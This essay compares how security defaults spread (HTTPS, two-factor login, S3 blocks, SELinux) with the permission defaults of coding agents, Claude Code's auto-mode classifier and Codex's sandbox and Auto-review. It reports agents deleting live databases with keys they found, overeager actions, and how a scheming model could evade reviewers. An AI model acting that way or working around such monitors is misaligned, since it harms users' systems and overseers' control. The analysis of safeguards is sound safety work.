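Until 2015, a website owner usually had to buy an HTTPS certificate, install it by hand and replace it before it expired. For *I Have No Idea What I'm Doing*, Krombholz, Mayer and colleagues ran experiments with 28 knowledgeable people and interviewed seven security auditors. They concluded that setting up HTTPS was far too complex even for skilled people.

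Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service, issued its first publicly trusted certificate in September 2015. Its certificates are free, and its software removes most of the work by obtaining and renewing them automatically. Companies that host websites could therefore turn on HTTPS for all their customers at once. By September 2018 Let's Encrypt was issuing a million certificates a day, partly because the website builders Squarespace and Shopify had adopted it.

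ISRG (2025), the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, estimates from Firefox data that the share of page loads using HTTPS rose worldwide from below 30% to about 80% in around five years. ISRG's *A Note from our Executive Director* gives the starting figure as 39%. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. The starting point is uncertain, but the share at least doubled on any of these figures.

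Let's Encrypt was one of several causes of the spread of HTTPS, and nobody can say how much each contributed. In 2014 Google began slightly favouring HTTPS sites in its search results, and from July 2018 Chrome labelled every HTTP page "Not secure". Large sites also adopted HTTPS early. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) found that most page visits already used HTTPS although only a minority of sites supported it, because that minority included the popular ones.

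There is little sign that website owners came to fear eavesdroppers. The Internet Security Research Group's ideal is a web where most owners never need to think about certificates. *If HTTPS Were Secure, I Wouldn't Need 2FA* (2019) reported misconceptions about HTTPS from interviews with 18 users and 12 administrators, when most page loads already used HTTPS.

Progress in Chrome then stalled for five years. Google contacted the companies responsible for most of the remaining HTTP traffic, and Thompson and colleagues report that many of them could have switched without much difficulty but had never thought about it. More arguments about eavesdropping would probably have done little to change that.

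Since 2022, Chrome users had been able to turn on a setting that asks for permission before opening an HTTP site. In October 2026, Google turned it on for everyone. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that people overlook the "Not secure" label, which appears only after the browser has exposed their data.

Google had first tested how much the new warning would bother people. The median user saw fewer than one a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Google kept the number down by exempting private addresses, such as office intranets and home routers. Oberoi (2026), in *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact*, adds that Chrome doesn't keep asking about a site the user has approved. The warning was practical only because automation had already made it rare. In 2015, it could have applied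 to more than half of all page loads, and users would have learned to click through it or changed browser.

### Two-factor login

Two-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password isn't enough to enter an account. Few people use it voluntarily. Fewer than 10% of active Gmail accounts had it in 2018, seven years after Google introduced it, according to Dark Reading.

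Developers did only a little better. In May 2022, GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer* reported that 16.5% of active GitHub users had turned on two-factor authentication, as had 6.44% of users of npm, a service where JavaScript programmers share reusable code. Red Hat Research Quarterly contrasts the 16.5% with 81% in an earlier study of developers. People who volunteer for research on login methods are probably more careful than most, and their answers may have been about accounts outside GitHub, so GitHub's own records are the better guide to what its users did.

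Attackers had taken over npm accounts that lacked two-factor login and tampered with the code there. GitHub, which owns npm, responded with a plan to require two-factor login on npm (GitHub, 2021). In May 2022 it announced that everyone who contributes code on GitHub would need it by the end of 2023. GitHub argued that a hijacked account endangers everyone who uses the developer's code. The developer, who has to take the precaution, therefore bears only part of the loss.

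GitHub's two-factor authentication (2FA) requirement took effect in stages from March 2023. Thirteen months later, GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reported that nearly 95% of the contributors who had received the requirement had enrolled. They had a simple reason to comply, since GitHub would otherwise restrict their accounts. A persuasion campaign would be unlikely to achieve that enrollment rate in a year.

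The 95% covers only the people GitHub had chosen, starting with those whose accounts could do the most damage. Among all active contributors, use of a second factor rose by 54% in relative terms, so if it started at 16.5%, it reached only about 25%. The true figure may be higher, because the 16.5% was a year old and described a slightly different group, but many GitHub users clearly still had none.

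GitHub also worked hard to make the change tolerable. It asked people to test their second factor 28 days after setting it up, and says this helped 25% of users fix a mistake or replace a lost factor before they lost access to their accounts. Support requests about two-factor login fell by a third, even though far more people were using it.

Cyber insurers also push companies to adopt two-factor login by asking about it on application forms. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had claimed to use two-factor login much more widely than it did, and the two sides agreed to void the policy. A case like this gives other firms a good reason to turn the feature on, whatever they think of their own risk of being hacked.

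There don't seem to be good figures on how many firms adopted two-factor login because an insurer asked. According to Dark Reading, Microsoft said in 2022 that 78% of organisations using Active Directory, its system for managing staff accounts, didn't protect user accounts with two-factor login. Insurers' demands had therefore not led to widespread adoption by then.

### Public cloud storage

Many companies store files in Amazon's S3 service, in containers called buckets. A bucket is private by default, but one wrong setting can open it to the whole internet. In June 2017 a security researcher found that Deep Root Analytics, a political data firm, had exposed records on about 198 million American voters this way.

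In 2018, Amazon introduced Block Public Access, a feature that overrides such mistakes. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022), from Amazon's cloud division, explains that the feature was on by default for buckets created through the website, but not for those created with typed commands or programs. Amazon extended the default to all new buckets in April 2023, and AWS (2023) confirmed on 28 April that the change was in place in every region.

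Railway had a similar gap before the PocketOS deletion, because it delayed deletions only when they were made through its website. Coding agents mostly work through commands and programs, so a safeguard that exists only on a website does little to restrain them.

The change required no work from most customers. According to Help Net Security's *Amazon S3 to apply security best practices for all new buckets*, most uses of S3 don't need public access, and customers who do need it can turn the block off after creating a bucket. Some of those customers also had to update the scripts that create their buckets.

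Amazon hasn't published before-and-after figures. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reported in 2024 that the block covered 79% of the buckets it examined, up from 73% a year earlier. The rise was modest partly because the new default didn't apply to existing buckets. The share of buckets open to the public stayed at about 1.5%. Some of those are meant to be public, since companies also use S3 to publish websites, so the figure can't show how many leaks the default prevented.

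Customers who created an Amazon storage bucket in May 2023 got protection against public access by default, whether or not they knew about the Deep Root Analytics data exposure. Amazon did not have to persuade them that they needed it.

### Code review

In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM described a formal method for inspecting code. Several people with assigned roles studied a program in advance, met for up to two hours to go through it, and recorded the errors they found. Inspections caught many bugs, but they took a lot of staff time and never became routine at most companies.

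Modern code review is much lighter. One colleague reads a small change on screen when convenient and leaves comments. GitHub, launched in 2008, built its pull requests around this exchange. *An Exploratory Study of the Pull-Based Software Development Model* (Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen, 2014) found that 14% of GitHub projects used pull requests. That figure understates the practice among teams, because many GitHub projects have only one author. In Stack Overflow's 2019 survey, most developers said they reviewed code as part of their work.

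Far more of the survey's respondents said they reviewed code because they saw value in it than because someone had told them to. That value had little to do with stopping attackers. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski et al., 2018) reports that Google introduced reviews mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) found that developers at Microsoft most often said they reviewed code to find defects. But only about 14% of the review comments in the study concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements to code that already worked. Reviews also taught people about parts of the program they hadn't written.

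Many teams already reviewed code before GitHub let them require it. In 2015 GitHub added protected branches, which let a team restrict changes to the shared version of its program, and it soon let teams require an approving review before a merge. This rule kept people from skipping an existing habit on a busy day, whereas the rule requiring two-factor login created a new one.

Code review is the best historical evidence that people can adopt the same practice for different reasons. A manager may want fewer bugs, a new employee may want to learn the program, and a security officer may want to stop any one person from slipping in a malicious change. But the reason affects how well the practice works. A reviewer who checks mainly for readability can easily approve clear code that contains a security hole.

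### Vista's dialogs and SELinux

Windows Vista, which Microsoft released to consumers in January 2007, asked for the user's permission whenever a program wanted administrator powers. Many ordinary programs at the time demanded those powers without needing them. Ben Fathi, a Microsoft vice president, reported in October 2008 that during Vista's first months users saw at least one prompt in half of their sessions, and that about 775,000 different programs had triggered one. Users approved 89% of the prompts, and Fathi worried that they were doing so out of habit. The same worry is natural for Claude Code, whose users approve nearly all of its prompts.

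Suppose a Vista user got two prompts a day and one in 1,000 concerned a harmful program. On average, the user would see a prompt for a harmful program once every 500 days, and after about a thousand harmless prompts would click "yes" by reflex. Even an attentive user would often have had trouble telling harmful programs from harmless ones, because the dialog gave little more than the program's name and publisher.

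The dialogs did partly succeed in changing how companies wrote software. David Cross, a Microsoft manager, said in 2008 that the company had meant them to annoy users, so that users would put pressure on software makers. By August 2008 the number of programs triggering prompts had fallen to about 168,000. But the dialogs mostly failed to help users spot harmful programs, and Windows 7 showed far fewer prompts.

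SELinux is closer to a sandbox. The US National Security Agency released it in 2000 as an addition to the Linux operating system. SELinux restricts which files and network connections each program may use, even when the program runs with an administrator's powers. If an attacker takes over a web server, SELinux can stop the server from reading anything except web pages.

The rules caused trouble when they didn't match how people used their machines. If an administrator moved a website to an unusual folder, the server might no longer be able to read it. The error message often looked like any other permission problem, so the administrator could spend hours checking the wrong settings. The administrator could also get rid of the problem with a single command that turned enforcement off.

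There is no reliable count of how many administrators ran that command. Guides to installing other software told readers to run it so often that Major Hayden, a systems engineer, set up a website called Stop Disabling SELinux. Fedora, a version of Linux sponsored by Red Hat, had already narrowed its SELinux rules in 2004 from covering nearly everything to covering a few exposed services.

The same technology did much better on phones. Android has fully enforced SELinux since 2014, and hardly any Android users have heard of it. Google and the phone makers write the rules and test them on each model before selling it, so they can find and fix faulty rules before customers encounter them.

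The table compares the practices by how much trouble they caused.

| Protection | Interruptions for a typical user | Ordinary work it could break | Who mostly had to fix that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated HTTPS certificates | None | Very little | Hosting companies |
| Chrome's 2026 warning | Fewer than one a week | Little, since the user can continue | Owners of HTTP sites |
| Two-factor login on GitHub | An extra step at some logins | Access, if the user loses a phone | GitHub and the user |
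| Amazon's public access block | None | Scripts that create public buckets | A minority of customers |
| Vista's dialogs | A prompt in half of sessions at first | Few tasks, though many needed an extra click | Software makers |
| SELinux on servers | None until something failed | Any unusual setup | Each administrator |

False alarms alone don't separate the successes from the failures. Most of Chrome's new warnings must also be false alarms, appearing when nobody is attacking the connection, but they are rare enough that users might still read them. Chrome turned the warnings on for everyone less than two months ago, so it is too early to know whether users do.

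Code review is an exception to the pattern, because developers have kept it even though it interrupts them constantly and may take a reviewer an hour a day. They probably keep it because they get better code and learn something in return, whereas clicking "yes" in Vista only gave users the program they had already asked for.

### Why developers use security tools

In *Quantifying Developers’ Adoption of Security Tools*, Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues surveyed people from 14 companies and five mailing lists about tools that search code for security holes. Developers who thought security was important were more likely to use these tools, but being able to see colleagues use them was a stronger predictor.

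NC State's *Researchers Tackle Issues Surrounding Security Tools for Software Developers* adds that company culture influenced whether developers used security tools almost as much as their peers did. Developers tended to use the tools if their bosses expected them to. Those who worked on products where security mattered were not much more likely to use them than other programmers, which is surprising if developers decide by weighing the risk.

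The survey followed interviews with 42 professional developers, some of whom trusted well-known programmers on the internet as much as their own colleagues. Emerson Murphy-Hill, who led the project, said in Dark Reading's *What Drives A Developer To Use Security Tools* that watching a colleague use a tool is a better testimonial than an outside recommendation. Unlike an outsider's recommendation, a colleague's example also shows that the tool works on the company's own code.

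The survey's design probably exaggerates the role of peers. In the first round, only 64 of the 194 people who answered the question about use had ever used security tools. To find more users, the researchers wrote to mailing lists for users of particular tools, and 59 of the 61 valid responses came from users. People on these lists regularly see others discussing the tool, so combining the two rounds makes contact with other users look like a stronger predictor of use than it might be within a single company.

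The survey also counted developers as regular users if their company's system scanned their code automatically. These developers may never have chosen the tool, and their colleagues' code is probably scanned too, so some apparent peer influence could come from company defaults. Under either explanation, personal worry plays a smaller role than the designers of most security campaigns assume.

### Experiments that varied the reason

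Two experiments on website owners come close to establishing whether a different argument would have changed what people did, which surveys can't do. In one, *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2019) wrote to the owners of sites with faulty HTTPS settings. For one kind of fault, they randomly assigned owners to read either about the harm to their visitors, such as warnings that would block the site, or more about the technical problem.

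The explanation made no detectable difference. With about 1,000 sites in each group, the experiment could have missed a gap of about five percentage points. It could also have missed a larger effect on people who read the message, since owners opened only about 60% of the emails that Google could track. Neither explanation worked very well, though. After eight weeks, between 7% and 34% of the owners who received a message had fixed the fault, depending on its type, and many would have done so anyway.

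In a second test, the researchers studied 715 sites whose certificates came from Symantec, a company that browser makers had stopped trusting. Chrome and Firefox were about to block visitors to these sites with a full-screen warning. About 90% of the owners replaced their certificates within 40 days. Owners who received a message did no better than those who didn't, though the group without a message had only 50 sites, so the test could have missed a modest effect. Still, the contrast with the first test suggests that the threat of losing visitors mattered far more than how the messages were worded.

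Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, found that the reason given to website owners mattered. They identified 4,754 German websites that used Google Analytics, a service that records visits, without turning on a setting that hides part of each visitor's internet address. They sent each owner one of three messages at random. One said that the omission harmed visitors' privacy, one said that it broke European data protection law, and one mentioned both the law and the fines.

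| Reason given | Owners who fixed the setting within about five weeks |
|---|---|
| No message | 7% |
| Harm to visitors' privacy | 30% |
| Breach of the law | 43% |
| Breach of the law, with possible fines | 50% |

The sender and the medium also mattered. By the end of the study, 76% of owners who received letters from a university's legal researchers had fixed the setting, the highest rate of any group. The lowest rate was 34%, among owners who received emails about privacy from computer scientists. Seven months later, fewer than 4% of the corrected sites had gone back to breaking the rule.

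The two results are compatible because Zeng and colleagues described the same problem in different ways, while Maass and colleagues warned some owners that they could personally be fined. Owners who responded to that threat didn't need to care more about privacy. Of those who complied, 36% avoided the issue by removing Google Analytics.

Neither experiment directly tests how to persuade a skeptic. Changing one privacy setting takes a few minutes, whereas working in a sandbox takes effort every week. More importantly, every message described a present problem. No group received a warning about what attackers might be able to do in ten years, so the results can't show how such a warning compares with a story about a deleted database.

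### What carries over to agents

Amazon's public access block is the closest model for restricting an agent's credentials. Most programming tasks don't need the power to delete a live database, just as most uses of S3 don't need public access. The Deep Root leak and the PocketOS deletion both depended on access that nobody had meant to give. A hosting company could issue every new key without the power to delete live databases unless the customer asks for it, and few customers would notice.

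Sandboxes are harder, because a coding agent has to run programs, install software and use the network. That makes a sandbox more like SELinux than like the block on public buckets. If a sandbox stops a download with an obscure error, a developer under pressure will find the command that turns it off. SELinux has a mode that records what it would have blocked without blocking anything, which lets administrators correct the rules first. The makers of coding tools could test a new rule this way on volunteers' projects before enforcing it. They can't copy Android completely, because software projects vary far more than phone models do.

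GitHub's success with two-factor login also depended on its power over its users. A developer whose colleagues and code are all on GitHub can't easily leave because of an extra login step. But someone who finds a coding agent too strict can quickly install another, as Tolinski did for his home server. A requirement may therefore work better if it comes from an employer, a hosting company or an insurer, because it then applies to whichever agent the developer uses.

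In all these cases, the people who made the decision believed in the threat, even if their users didn't think about it. GitHub had seen attackers take over npm accounts, and Amazon's customers had leaked data in public. Someone at an AI company or a hosting company can likewise see that agents have deleted databases and adopt safeguards on behalf of millions of skeptics. The evidence that agents deliberately deceive people is newer, and most of the expected harm from deception lies in the future. None of these practices spread widely while the people in charge of them still disagreed about whether the threat would arrive.

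The practices that succeeded also spread slowly. HTTPS use took about five years to climb, and Chrome's warning for all users came six years after that. Amazon took more than four years to extend a default from its website to programs. A certificate did much the same job in 2026 as in 2015, so the delay left people exposed for longer but didn't make certificates obsolete. Agents are improving much faster, so a sandbox that takes five years to become standard may have been designed for agents that nobody uses any more.

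## How coding tools set their defaults

Coding tools can change their defaults much faster than browsers did. In March 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve almost every command. By the end of August, an AI classifier was making most of those decisions in new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. OpenAI's Codex relies on a sandbox that is on by default. With either tool, developers who think AGI is hype get a safeguard anyway, so their protection depends largely on how well the vendor chose it.

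### From prompts to auto mode

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file edit and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default "purposefully conservative", but says that users couldn't start a large task and walk away, because the agent would soon stop and wait for them.

Users who tired of the prompts could turn on a sandbox, which Anthropic describes as safe but hard to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. They could also use bypass mode, which needed no upkeep but offered very little protection. Bypass mode still keeps a few checks. For example, if the agent tries to delete the user's home folder, Claude Code asks first, and refuses if nobody answers within two minutes. A recent version added a setting, whose name includes "even more dangerously skip permissions",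 that removes this check too.

Users could also write rules that let chosen commands run without a prompt. A rule that allows any command starting with "python" is broader than one that allows only a project's tests, because a Python program can delete files or send them anywhere.

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. Very broad rules were therefore used by either nearly half of active users or about a quarter, depending on whether those two percentages are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. 62% of users had either tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. A strict default had left many people with little protection,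 much as Vista's dialogs did.

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a preview for its Team plan, and still recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August it made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. In the August announcement, Anthropic didn't repeat the advice about isolation, but it told users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In late October it began extending the default to most of its other Claude apps. Auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor on nearly every account, including those that businesses run through cloud providers.

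The new default doesn't reach everyone who needs it. People who had already chosen another starting mode kept it, although many got a one-time question about switching. Someone who had set Claude Code to start in bypass mode stays there unless they agree to switch. The default does more for people with overly broad rules, because Claude Code sets those rules aside in auto mode and sends the commands to the classifier.

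### How the classifier decides

In auto mode, Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order, which Anthropic sets out in its documentation:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can forbid an action, require a prompt, or allow a narrow command.
2. Claude Code then allows the agent to read files and to edit those in the project folder, apart from some sensitive ones such as the tool's own settings.
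3. Almost everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue.

At launch the classifier worked in two stages. The first made a quick yes-or-no decision and leaned towards blocking, so it wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions. The second rechecked whatever the first had stopped, reasoning step by step. This cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% of harmless actions but let through more of the dangerous ones.

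The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, since an attacker could hide instructions there. A separate filter scans that material for prompt injection before the agent sees it.

Anthropic divides the classifier's rules into hard and soft ones. The built-in hard rule forbids sending private data to outside parties. At Anthropic, for instance, auto mode stopped Claude from publishing an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive had failed. Users can't override a hard block by request, so anyone who wants the action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

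The soft rules cover destructive actions such as deploying to a live system or deleting cloud storage in bulk. A user can clear a soft block by asking for that exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the blocked action. At launch, when an unattended run had nobody to ask, Claude Code ended the run at this limit. It now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This prevents false alarms from ending the run, but it also gives an agent that is trying to get around a block more attempts.

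The classifier also now lets agents push changes straight to a project's main branch by default, which it blocked at launch. A team that wants a person to review changes first has to add its own rule or protect the branch on GitHub. Anthropic has tightened other rules over the same months, for example by blocking requests for a cloud machine's own credentials. Users who never open the settings get all of these changes, probably without noticing.

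Auto mode now blocks Terraform's destroy command by default, so it might well have saved Grigorev's database. But the classifier wouldn't have received the contents of the file that described his real platform, and he had just told the agent to delete some duplicates. In most of the failures that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for it. Grigorev's request could easily have caused the same error.

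### The evidence for the new default

In August, Anthropic published two comparisons between auto mode and human approval. For the first, a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

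The testers caught only 6 commands that the classifier missed. The classifier caught 800 that the testers missed, both caught 137, and both missed 110. If testers like these had also reviewed everything the classifier approved, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers had little reason to be careful, because they weren't working on their own projects and approving a dangerous command had no consequences for them. Developers with a live database at risk may well read prompts more closely, but they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier.

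The study also doesn't report a false-alarm rate, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% figure from launch suggests that auto mode is far from blocking everything, though it comes from an earlier version and from the work of Anthropic's own staff.

For the second comparison, Anthropic used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and, separately, how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm score of 7 was about as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

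This is much weaker evidence, because the sessions were not a random sample. Suppose the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse. The announcement gives neither flagging rate. Auto mode was also optional at the time, and the people who chose it may have been more careful or doing safer work.

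Anthropic also brought in two outside companies. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and suggested improvements to the classifier. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with a similar automatic reviewer. (OpenAI updated that reviewer shortly afterwards.)

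The Trajectory Labs result provides little evidence about auto mode. Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all of the attacks by themselves (only 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode), so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The other tests are more informative about how often the classifier fails.

| Test | What the classifier had to catch | Share it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at launch | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
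| Anthropic, at launch | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Study with paid testers | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research | Artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% |

The test on 52 real actions is the most realistic but also the smallest, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

Some of the customer evidence for auto mode is weaker than it looks. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the classifier is "doing real work". But a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions would produce at least one false alarm in 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 actions. False alarms alone could therefore explain the figure, so it doesn't show whether the classifier stopped anything dangerous at Gusto.

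Auto mode very probably stops more dangerous commands than a typical user clicking through prompts. It may not stop more than a user who reads each prompt, and Anthropic said at launch that it was "arguably a regression" for such a person. Such users may be rare. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 people who use coding agents, in which 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved some kind of action without a close look.

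People do pay attention to some requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, but 3% of permission prompts. A plan comes up once per task and concerns what the user wants, so it is worth reading. This suggests that the problem with permission prompts is how many there are and what they are about, and that asking people about a few important decisions could still be useful.

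Auto mode can appeal to a skeptic because it can pass the cost test without any assumptions about AGI. The developer in the earlier example has time worth $100 an hour and expects to lose $2,000 a year to deletions. If manual approval means 50 prompts a day at five seconds each, it takes about 15 hours over 220 working days, which costs $1,530. If it prevents 13.6% of the loss, it saves only $272. Auto mode takes almost none of the developer's time and saves $1,780 if it prevents 89% of the loss. These figures treat the catch rates from the study as shares of the loss prevented, which favors auto mode, but auto mode would still come out ahead with a much lower catch rate.

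### Codex and other tools

OpenAI made the sandbox the main safeguard in Codex. By default on a developer's machine, the agent can read files, and can edit files and run commands in the project folder, without asking. Commands have no network access, and web searches return stored copies of pages, which gives attackers fewer chances to plant instructions. The agent asks the user before going beyond these limits. In a folder without version control, where a bad edit may be hard to undo, Codex recommends read-only access.

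The sandbox removes most of the interruptions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted someone, but with Auto-review, an optional mode, a second agent judged them instead, approving 713 and rejecting seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections, and the other three reached a person.

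Auto-review can also miss violations. In OpenAI's tests, it rejected about 90% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and human and automated attackers found ways to mislead it. It is also optional. According to OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), desktop app users must enable Auto-review or full access in the settings before that option appears in the menu.

OpenAI couldn't make sandboxing the default for all Codex users until someone built a sandbox that worked on Windows. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the Windows version had no sandbox in September 2025, so users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access.

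The table compares the two tools as a developer finds them on first use.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Optional | On |
| Network access for commands | Available, subject to the classifier | Off unless the user approves |
| Who judges risky actions | The classifier | The user |
| What runs without review | Reading files and editing those in the project | Reading files, and edits and commands in the project |
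| Least restricted mode | Bypass mode | Full access |
| Settings administrators can lock | Bypass mode, auto mode, forbidden commands | Sandbox modes, the choice of reviewer, web search |

These defaults leave different gaps. Codex's sandbox lets an agent delete a folder of photos inside the project, even if nobody has backed them up, and no reviewer sees the command because it stays in the project. Claude Code's classifier has a rule against destroying files that existed before the session.

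At PocketOS, the agent found a key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a remote database. Codex's default sandbox restricts reading less than writing, so the agent might still have found the key, but it would have needed the user's approval to contact Railway. Claude Code's classifier should block an agent that searches for other keys after a login error. Either default could still have failed, since the user might have approved the request and the classifier might have missed the search. Claude Code users can reduce both kinds of risk by turning on the sandbox as well as auto mode.

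Codex is open source, including its reviewer's default policy, so outsiders can check what the policy permits. Claude Code users can print the classifier's built-in rules with a single command. This access helps skeptics who distrust AI companies judge the defaults for themselves.

*Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported in October that GitHub Copilot and Cursor also have built-in sandboxes. However, a built-in sandbox protects only the people who use it, and Claude Code, for example, has one but does not turn it on for everybody.

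### What employers can lock

A company can override these defaults for its staff, as OpenAI does for its own use of Codex. OpenAI requires the agent to stay in the sandbox, turns on Auto-review, and lets the agent contact only expected sites unless someone approves another. Its employees therefore work under stricter limits than new customers but see fewer prompts.

An administrator of Claude Code can disable bypass mode, auto mode or both, and can forbid particular commands. Soft rules set by the company are weaker, because a developer can add an exception that overrides them. Anthropic advises companies to put firm limits in the permission system, which acts before the classifier. Even there, a rule that requires a prompt before "git push" misses the same command with an extra option between the two words.

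Claude Code also doesn't let a project's own files turn on auto mode or bypass mode. Otherwise, a developer could download a stranger's project and lose the permission prompts without knowing.

Employers can use the same controls to loosen supervision. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Its platform engineering manager, quoted in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), said that letting everyone build their own workflows without monitoring would be "very dangerous". He also set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, such as emails.

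Gusto also routes its agents' connections to other services through a system that restricts what the agents can do. Even so, one of its cloud engineers turns off auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, so they probably had better experiences than most. But they show that enthusiastic users of auto mode can still want other safeguards where a mistake would do serious damage.

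### The reasons vendors give

Anthropic justified the old default as safe and justifies the new one as safer, less disruptive and more productive. None of these reasons depends on future AI. Anthropic listed a model with its own goals among the threats when it described the classifier's design, but it tuned the classifier to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because those were the failures it had examples of.

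OpenAI's reasons for the sandbox are similar. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, November 2026) describes how Codex runs commands within limits that the user controls. Bolin explains that running commands on someone's computer carries risk, so OpenAI adds protections to the tool as well as training the model to behave well. Trębacz and colleagues justify Auto-review by pointing to the side effects of too many approval prompts. Some people switch to full access, and a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command that starts with "python". One user had set Codex to always allow a command that launches another copy of Codex with no restrictions.

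Trębacz and colleagues discuss future AI, but partly as a reason to relax controls. In a section about the "far future", which they say in a footnote may mean late 2026, they hope that agents will one day deserve the same permissions as employees. They also warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. They recommend other methods against scheming, including monitoring the model's written reasoning.

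A skeptic could therefore accept nearly every reason that either company gives for its defaults. This is good evidence that present failures can justify a widely used safeguard, at least when the vendor makes the decision. It is weaker evidence of what motivated the people who decided, because both companies have warned about the dangers of advanced AI for years, and their engineers may care about those dangers more than they say in posts for customers.

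### Commercial interest

Both companies benefit commercially when agents work longer without stopping. Customers who pay by usage spend more on an agent that runs all night than on one that waits until morning for approval. Anthropic says auto mode makes models built for long tasks, such as Claude Opus 5, more practical. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests by morning.

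Anthropic also reports that people who use auto mode on its business plans submit about 25% more pull requests. Some of that difference may arise because the keenest users of a coding agent, who probably submit more anyway, were more likely to adopt auto mode. More pull requests also do not necessarily mean more useful software, particularly if somebody has to review them all.

This may have influenced which comparison Anthropic published, though it doesn't make the safety results false. Anthropic compared auto mode with people clicking through prompts, a baseline that auto mode beats easily. A comparison with auto mode inside a sandbox would have been more useful for choosing a default, because that combination might prevent more harm but cause users more trouble.

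Commercial interest also helps predict which safeguards will become defaults. Classifiers and sandboxes let an agent do more before it has to ask for permission, so they attract customers as well as improve safety. Anthropic stopped charging its individual and team customers for the classifier's extra computing. Independent monitoring for deception has much less commercial benefit, because it doesn't speed up the agent and few customers are asking for it. Unless it becomes very cheap, vendors will probably need a reason other than sales to turn it on for everyone.

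### Legal requirements

Laws can affect a default without mentioning coding agents. In organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, a 1996 American law that protects health records, Claude Code still starts by asking the user to approve actions. HIPAA doesn't specify how a coding agent should ask for permission, so Anthropic chose this default for those customers. Developers in these organisations can still switch to auto mode or bypass mode unless an administrator prevents it.

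If the results of the study with paid testers apply here, this exception gives some of the people who handle the most sensitive data the less effective check. Anthropic may have other reasons for it. For instance, a hospital's lawyers might want a record that a named person approved each action, even if that person rarely read the prompts.

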